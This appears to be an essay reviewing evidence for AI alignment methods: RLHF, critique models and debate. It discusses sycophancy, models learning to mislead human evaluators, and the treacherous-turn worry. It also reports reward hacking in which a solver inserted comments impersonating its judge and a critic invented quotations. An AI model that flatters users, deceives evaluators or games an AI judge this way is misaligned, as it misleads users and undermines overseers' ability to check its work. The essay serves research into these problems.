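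The main objection to selective confirmation is that it works only in hindsight. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, Kyle Stanford (2003) argues that we need "prospectively applicable" criteria, ones that scientists could have used before they knew which parts of a theory would survive. The historical record isn't encouraging, because scientists have treated claims that were later dropped as essential to their theories. James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy moving between bodies must be in some material medium on the way. Antoine Lavoisier could hardly conceive of how heat behaves without a special fluid. August Weismann argued that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material.

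Psillos answers that we can identify what made an old theory succeed without looking at its replacement. Einstein, for example, didn't need general relativity to accept that Newton's law of attraction accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit. Vickers replies more modestly that it is easier to identify what a success *doesn't* support. Bohr could have noticed at the time that the calculation worked without the orbits. The dispute continues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports recent counterexamples from nuclear physics and from the 19th-century theory that bad air causes disease. Vickers's reply is quite useful for assessing safety arguments. A critic can show that a product's success leaves a premise untested by showing that a weaker premise would have been enough, without explaining what did cause the success.

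Fresnel's own theory predicted the bright spot, but when a training technique succeeds, the success belongs to a descendant that may have dropped parts of the original design. Crediting the original design's whole safety argument is a little like crediting the caloric theory with the achievements of modern thermodynamics. The credit makes sense only for the parts that the descendant kept.

Engineers can learn which parts of a technique mattered sooner than historians can, because they can remove a component, retrain the model and see what happens. But these tests usually measure how much each part contributes to the model's usefulness, and by that measure the random checks on the ministry's report summaries would look pointless. Physicists have good reason to drop an assumption that contributes nothing to any prediction, but a product's safety may depend on a component that contributes nothing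 to its sales. Companies also have a reason to cut components that cost money and don't improve the product. We should therefore expect some descendants of a technique to lack features that the original safety argument relied on.

### Whether failure counts for more

Treating a descendant's success as weak evidence for the safety argument but its failure as strong evidence against it would be inconsistent in one case, when success is exactly as likely whether or not S is true. The same is then true of failure, so neither result should change anyone's mind. A critic who thinks that ChatGPT's popularity has no bearing on the argument for human feedback would have had to say the same if ChatGPT had flopped.

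When the ratio is close to 1 but not equal to it, a success changes belief only slightly, but a failure can change it much more. In the example, the product had a 10% chance of selling badly if S is true and a 15% chance if S is false. Poor sales would have lowered the probability of S from 30% to about 22%, while good sales raised it by only one point. Good sales were expected either way, so they carried little information. The two possible changes cancel out when each is weighted by its probability. The table gives the corresponding figures for each observation, with one test added. All the numbers are illustrative, and each claim starts at 30%.

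| Observation | Claim | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prototype writes better software | F | 0.80 | 0.05 | 87% | 8% |
| The product sells well, once the prototype works | S | 0.90 | 0.85 | 31% | 22% |
| Cross-examination exposes flaws in simple code | S | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% | 10% |
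| Cross-examination exposes flaws in code too hard for the engineer | S | 0.60 | 0.20 | 56% | 18% |

A failed prototype lowers the probability of the plan but not of the safety claim. If F and S are again independent, F drops to 8% and "F and S" drops from 9% to about 2.5%, while S stays at 30%. *Irrelevant Conjunction* (Crupi and Tentori, 2010) extends the tacking problem to cases like this one, where the evidence counts against the original hypothesis. The plan loses fewer percentage points than F does, so tacking on an irrelevant claim reduces the drop after a failure as well as the gain after a success. Concluding from the failed prototype that cross-examination can't keep an AI honest would be the funders' mistake in reverse.

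Failure is the strongest evidence against S when it happens in an easy case. The test in the third row uses code that the engineer can check. Passing it is weak evidence for S, because even an unsound method will often work on such code. A failure should change belief much more, because according to S the method works even on code nobody can follow, and a method that fails on simple code is unlikely to do better on harder code. So it is consistent to take little reassurance from a chatbot's good behavior on everyday questions and yet to worry if it deceives its users about them.

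But a failure counts against the safety argument only if it involves the features the argument relies on. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself, because scientists also need assumptions about their instruments and other theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when a prediction fails, it may be hard to tell which assumption was at fault. A training technique can fail because the raters were careless, the model was too small, or the developers left out something the original design required.

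In the last case, the failure may even support the original argument. When feedback stopped early, the 2017 method produced endless Pong rallies, which is weak evidence that it needed people to keep giving corrections, as its safety argument assumed. Similarly, if a company dropped the cross-examiner and its AI programmer began hiding flaws, that would not be evidence against S.

Failures are harder to interpret when the models are weak. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie presumably applies only to debaters who can find the refutation. If a small model fails to expose a flaw in simple code, a larger one might still succeed, so the drop to 10% in the table would be too large. Researchers can partly check for this by asking the cross-examiner about the flaw in private. If it explains the flaw correctly but the engineer still sides with the programmer, lack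 of skill at finding flaws is no longer a good explanation for the failure, and the result counts against S.

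## Human feedback training

RLHF's developers first had to answer the objection that training on human judgments was impractical, an objection Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A reinforcement learning program can need thousands of hours of practice. If having people rate all of that practice was too expensive, there seemed little point in asking whether the method was safe.

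Besides the difficulty of evaluating consequences, Christiano worried that an AI might behave well until it is in a position to do serious harm, which researchers call a *treacherous turn*. The harm could come too fast for anyone to correct, and it is hard to tell during training how likely such a turn is. Christiano expected that simple versions of the approach might be "totally unworkable" for these reasons, though perhaps only after AI had transformed society.

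The fairly modest case for RLHF was that it would fix the basic problems of untuned models, give more ambitious designs a base, and show that people could afford to train AI with human feedback.

### The answer to the cost objection

Christiano and colleagues tested the 2017 method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the program. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

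The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a program trained on the game's score. Overtaking is hard to discover by trial and error, and the contractors rewarded any progress towards it.

By the paper's estimate, training on an Atari game cost about $36 in human labor, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. At those prices, cutting the labor cost further would hardly have mattered. A result like this would have been very unlikely if the cost objection had been right, so it is strong evidence that people could train AI this way at a reasonable price.

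The experiments also support the safety argument, though less strongly. Learning from people was meant to handle goals that nobody can write down. With 800 comparisons, a simulated two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300 a program learned to drive level with the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them. Nobody had a formula for either behavior. But the researchers gave this feedback themselves, and anyone can see whether a robot is standing on one leg. The result supports the easier half of the argument, that people can teach what they can recognize.

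### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is the best-known result for RLHF, and it is easy to misread. Both models had learned to predict the next word of internet text, but only InstructGPT was trained further, using about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The raters compared the models on requests from OpenAI's customers, which this further training was meant to handle.

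A model that only predicts text may not treat a request as something to answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story. People who compared answers preferred those of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was a hundred times larger. The small model had no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it had been trained to do what people wanted. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

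At the full size of 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT had already learned to respond to requests by imitating contractors' answers. The most useful comparison for RLHF is with a model of the same size that had only imitated such answers, and raters preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time. Learning from rankings therefore improved the model substantially, at least as measured by the kind of preferences it was trained to satisfy. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

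Some other measures are further from the training signal. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. The advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues thought following such instructions was perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

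One flaw in InstructGPT seems to have come from the raters' instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers had told contractors to reward expressions of uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned this preference too strongly. The contractors presumably would have accepted a direct answer to this question. This is a harmless version of the problem in the 2017 grasping experiment.

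### What made ChatGPT succeed

ChatGPT's success is evidence about RLHF only if RLHF caused much of it. In 2023, Christiano doubted that it had, writing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitation learning worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which he estimated was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

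The two sides were arguing about whether RLHF research had done harm by speeding up AI. This gave them unusual incentives, so the developer of the technique gave it less credit than its critic did.

Christiano's main evidence was a comparison between two models OpenAI had sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. He described the first as having supervised tuning and the second as having RLHF, and he had seen only modest differences between them. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it very easy to try, and that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

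Other commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback. According to OpenAI's index of its models, it was trained to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, without a reward model or the usual reinforcement learning. The two models may also have had different training data. A modest difference between them therefore suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered little, but does not show how much the human ratings mattered.

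Users' impressions also conflicted. One commenter, who had tried to hold dialogues with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. Text-davinci-003 came out only a few days before ChatGPT, so its failure to become a sensation is very weak evidence about the role of the interface.

A few weeks later Habryka brought up Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for hostile replies. If Microsoft had spent a few months training Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, then Sydney showed what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF. Habryka considered Sydney "economically unviable". But this account of Sydney's training came from guesses by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. One commenter accepted the guess but concluded that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Unlike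 earlier models without RLHF, Sydney repeated itself a great deal. It could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find.

The most plausible suggestion in the thread was a commenter's guess that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but has a bigger effect on how often it gives bad ones, which matters a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. If this is right, RLHF was one of several causes of ChatGPT's success, and it contributed through something close to safety. But the bad answers in question were ones that would look terrible in a newspaper. Christiano made the same distinction in his post, writing that RLHF produces models that avoid things that look bad, while "some things which look fine but are actually bad" remain.

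### Wrong answers that convince people

Training on approval could make those remaining problems worse, because a model can earn approval by being right or by being convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much a model learns to do each. They used two kinds of task with answers they could check independently. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

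They then had people judge the outputs from before and after RLHF. They hired 35 experienced readers for the reading questions, who could read the story and had three minutes to judge. They hired 10 students with programming experience for the programs, who could run the code and had ten minutes. They paid evaluators more for better judgments. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

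| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

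Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent as much time on the later outputs, or slightly more, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The model's arguments had become more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs had become harder to read, and some of them passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on real correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

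Many researchers cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as a natural example of RLHF going wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in its reading task. The training code had cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer from the text it was given. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so the training could only reward answers for sounding right. When Chandna et al. reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

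Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They also tried the newer setup with the original cut stories and uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so missing text can't fully explain the original result. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result seems more reliable. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

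In a reply included in a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team said that truncation is common in popular training software. They also said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real people don't have time to check a long source for every answer. That is reasonable to simulate, but the original paper hadn't mentioned it.

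The reply also doesn't address the case where oversight is most worrying, when the model knows something the overseer doesn't. In the original training, neither the model nor the reward model could read the whole story, and in the repeat both could. A much better test would use a reward model that couldn't read the whole story to train a model that could, but neither team ran it. A model trained without the whole story was likely to learn persuasion whether or not RLHF misleads people under normal conditions, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the reading result should change belief very little. The programming result deserves more weight.

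### Flattery

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, provides better evidence. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had made the model strikingly *sycophantic*, meaning that it gave users the answers they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

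Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the usual behavioral tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the test and trial results, and it relied on the results. Users ought to like a model that flatters them, so a favorable trial was likely whether the update was good or merely flattering, which made the trial less informative than the experts'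 vaguer impressions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight bias in the reward can become a large one in behavior. Suppose a user states something false and the model agrees with probability $p$ before RLHF. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn the same reward, all correcting answers earn the same reward, and agreement earns $\Delta$ more than correction. If $\beta$ is the strength of the training, the probability $p'$ of agreeing afterwards satisfies

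$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\beta\Delta}$$

A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree about 40% of the time afterward with $\beta\Delta = 1$, and about 65% of the time with $\beta\Delta = 2$. If the reward favored correction instead, with $\beta\Delta = -1$, agreement would fall to about 8%. The same training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether the reward favors agreement or correction. Real rewards vary within each group, and under strong training a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

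Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor sycophantic answers. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The model they tested was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

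They think the raters themselves lean toward flattery and the reward model learned this preference correctly. The safety argument assumes that a model can learn what people approve of and that people approve of what they actually want. On this account, the first assumption held up well, and flattery is a failure of the second. However, their theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and the experiment used mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

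The behavior may also depend on who does the rating. InstructGPT's contractors followed written instructions to rate answers to other people's requests, while ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own. People with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent ones. The GPT-4o update fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice, but doubt that anyone has shown how much this happens with paid annotators.

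Other work suggests that human preferences play a smaller and less consistent role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including Chatbot Arena. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

The effect of model size is also disputed. Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy, but larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it.

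### A correct diagnosis

Plain RLHF ran into problems, as Christiano had predicted. These failures count heavily against RLHF as a complete solution, because if approval were a good enough goal, a model trained on it shouldn't encourage people's worst impulses in ordinary conversation. But hardly any of RLHF's developers believed it was a complete solution, and their reasons for doubt look stronger now than they did in 2017.

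The outcomes match the predictions only partly, though. The programming result fits well with Christiano's first worry, that consequences are hard to evaluate, since the evaluators couldn't find the bugs in the ten minutes they had. GPT-4o's flattery fits less well, because OpenAI could see within a few days that something was wrong. The reward came from people reacting to one answer at a time, while the problem was obvious to people who looked at the pattern across answers. None of these cases is evidence for or against a treacherous turn. Christiano considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence as opposed to 50%.

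The withdrawal of the update also gives some support to the original 2017 argument, in which people watch the system's behavior throughout training and correct what goes wrong. OpenAI did correct the fault, but the correction came after release, from people outside the training loop, and depended on the fault being visible. A model that flattered only users who would never notice might have stayed in service much longer.

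Some critics think RLHF makes this kind of fault more likely to survive, because it removes the visible symptoms and gives developers a false sense of security. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He also argued that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which researchers need in order to study the problem. The GPT-4o update was a realistic example, but the critics may have been right about the false sense of security, since OpenAI released the model because its tests looked good.

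If RLHF's successes support amplification and debate because they build on it, and its failures support them because they are the proposed remedy, then no result from RLHF could count against them. Keeping the claims separate avoids this problem. RLHF's successes show that training AI on human judgments is practical, which all of these designs require, and its failures show that unaided judgments aren't good enough. Neither shows that judgments made with AI help would be good enough, because correctly identifying a problem doesn't establish that a proposed fix will work.

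RLHF also has a mixed record as a base for further methods. One participant in the 2023 discussion had expected debate and splitting hard questions into easier ones to start working on fairly small language models, but was off by about two orders of magnitude. The same participant wrote that most of the follow-up work did poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models.

The repeat of the reading experiment gives a little evidence for the plan. When the model and the reward model both had access to the story, the same kind of training that had taught persuasion taught the model to answer correctly, as we would expect if much of the trouble lies in what the overseer can see. But in that experiment the researchers could supply the missing text. When the overseer can't follow the work at all, the missing understanding has to come from somewhere else, and the 2018 designs were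 meant to get it from other AI systems.

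## Critique models and debate

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question and argue in short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training repeats the game many times, usually with one model playing both sides, so that each side faces an equally good opponent. After training, the debates are no longer necessary, because a debater's opening answer should already be one it could defend.

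The paper's example is a debate about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the time of year and every other destination, but the debate follows a single line of objections. If Alice had a better objection than the passport, she would have used it, so one line of argument between strong debaters is evidence about all the lines they didn't take.

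### Why lying should lose

The safety argument has roughly five steps:

1. The judge can't assess the whole answer but can assess a small enough piece of it.
2. When one debater lies, the other can find the lie and narrow the dispute to a piece that exposes it. This is the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.
3. Lying therefore loses against a good opponent. At equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy, both sides tell the truth.
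4. Training gets close to that equilibrium.
5. Debaters who are only close to the equilibrium are still honest.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the second step by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000. There are really 168, but the judge has no time to count them. Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, which contain 95 and 73. If her two counts add up to 170, at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. She then has to split that half in the same way. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

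Complexity theory makes the idea more general. Replace the judge with a program $H$ that can do only a modest amount of work, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge $H$ rules for her. Without debaters, $H$ can answer only the questions it can work out alone. With Alice alone, it can answer any question whose solution is easy to check, like a sudoku. With both debaters and enough turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using a modest amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

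The proof assumes that both sides play perfectly. Bob has to know which half of the range Alice miscounted, which could take an enormous amount of computing for numbers with hundreds of digits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats this as a limitation of the original framework, because the honest debater might need exponentially many steps. It introduces protocols in which an honest debater needs only a modest number of steps and can still win against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more.

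Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only". They worried that people accept arguments for what they already believe, and that debaters might be honest at the equilibrium but not near it. Their one formal experiment used a program instead of a human judge, and a search algorithm instead of trained debaters. The judge had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This advantage depended a good deal on the rules, since the honest player won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

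Recursive reward modeling also uses AI to help people evaluate work that would be too hard to judge alone, but the helper need not be a rival. In one example from Leike and colleagues, an AI runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second AI reviews whether the experiments were sound and the paper is clear, and the user judges the paper with the help of that review. Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate their own staff. As the tasks get harder, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and has to trust the helpers with the rest. Debate requires less trust in any one system, because a rival has an incentive to expose that system's mistakes.

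### Models that find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built the first of OpenAI's critique models by training language models to imitate human-written criticisms of summaries. They then asked reviewers to list the flaws in a summary, either without help or with eight of the model's criticisms. Reviewers who had the criticisms found about 50% more flaws, most of them minor.

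To check whether reviewers were simply accepting bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The people who planted the flaws judged similar shares of the reviewers' criticisms to be valid, 73% without help and 71% with it.

A critic can help only with flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared a model's abilities to generate answers, detect flaws in them, and explain those flaws. They had the model write two answers and choose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. The second used its written criticisms, with people judging whether each was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect more flaws than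 it can explain.

Models detected more flaws in summaries than they could explain, and the gap was about as wide in large models as in small ones. The results on four artificial tasks were mixed. Models detected more than they could explain on logic puzzles, but the reverse was true for addition and for a reading test. The gap is a problem for debate as well as for critique models, since a debater who can tell that an answer is wrong but can't show the judge why will lose to a confident liar. More encouragingly, larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize.

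In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train **CriticGPT**, a more ambitious critic for computer code, from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had caught it. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

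Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model with ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to catch inserted bugs as well as CriticGPT did.

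The critic also helped find problems in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. Part of the difference is probably due to which answers the critic flagged, but picking out suspicious answers is also useful.

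CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the improved reviews would write better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed it would, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the training data and make the result worse.

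AI models now often give the ratings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers rely heavily on experts' labels and language models' ratings for work that no program can check, such as fiction or experiment design. Because the models' ratings can be unreliable and easy to exploit, developers often have experts write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A rubric can work well for the faults its writer expected, but if a model finds an unexpected way to satisfy the criteria, there is no opponent to point this out.

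### What a single critic leaves out

CriticGPT had no opponent to dispute its critiques. When it invented a bug, the contractor had to notice, whereas in a debate the defender of the code would have had a reason to object. The contractors did make the critic's task harder by looking for bugs that its current version missed in at least one of three attempts. But this was done by people over a few rounds of data collection, and the model that wrote the code wasn't learning to get its code past the critic.

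Steps three to five of the argument for debate are about what happens when both sides keep adapting to each other. CriticGPT's training had no such contest, so it had no honest or dishonest equilibrium to reach.

The judge wasn't clearly weaker than both sides either. CriticGPT found more bugs than the contractors did, but during training the contractors usually knew the answer because they had planted the bug. The code was also short, and human reviewers could run it. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling and suggest that one round of critique may be much weaker than debate.

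### Testing debate itself

Most early experiments with language asked whether debates help a judge, without training the debaters. In a common design, a judge answers a question about a story of several thousand words without reading it, while the debaters can read it and show the judge verified quotations. Researchers compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, often a wrong one, and nobody argues back. (Methods called "multi-agent debate", in which models discuss a question and vote, usually have no such judge.)

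*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers hired half of the New York University debate team. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. A later study with AI debaters found the same, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that this trend held for debaters trained against copies of themselves.

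But the judges in these experiments did not have the story, and might have understood it if they had read it. Debate may have helped mainly by giving them the right quotations. Michael reports that DeepMind researchers got no positive results when they tried other tasks, including science questions with no hidden text. Michael also pointed out that more accurate judges are only a means to training more truthful models.

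**Training both sides.** Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the training itself in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

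In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The reward $r$ was the share of votes in the solution's favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that saw the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was $1-r$.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

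The peak was slightly higher too, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the benefit may come from slower training.

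They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words. The baseline solver then fooled it even faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge and one critique. Someone who believed the debate argument would have predicted this, since a weaker judge should depend more on the debaters.

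The transcripts are less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Even with the normal judge, the critic got worse during training. It was told to confirm correct solutions and at first often did, but later it almost never did and instead picked at the wording of the problem, because confirming a solution lowered its reward.

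This setup differs slightly from the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which both debaters may defend the same answer and neither has to lie. The critic's behavior therefore doesn't refute their claim about equilibrium, but it does mean that the benefit came from something other than two honest debaters. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which the solver also became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

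Debate also needed a restriction that isn't part of the original argument. When critiques could be any length, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but these limits also stop a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

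Another experiment suggests why a truthful critic might struggle. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found that a model may be unable to explain a flaw that it can detect. In this experiment, the critic could learn to detect flaws but had trouble convincing a weaker judge of them.

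Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic makes a weaker judge's ratings more accurate when the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. They didn't train the debaters. They used five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers.

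| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the judge's approval rate for bad answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and it didn't reject many more good ones. This is a useful improvement in a reward because approving bad answers teaches the model to produce more of them.

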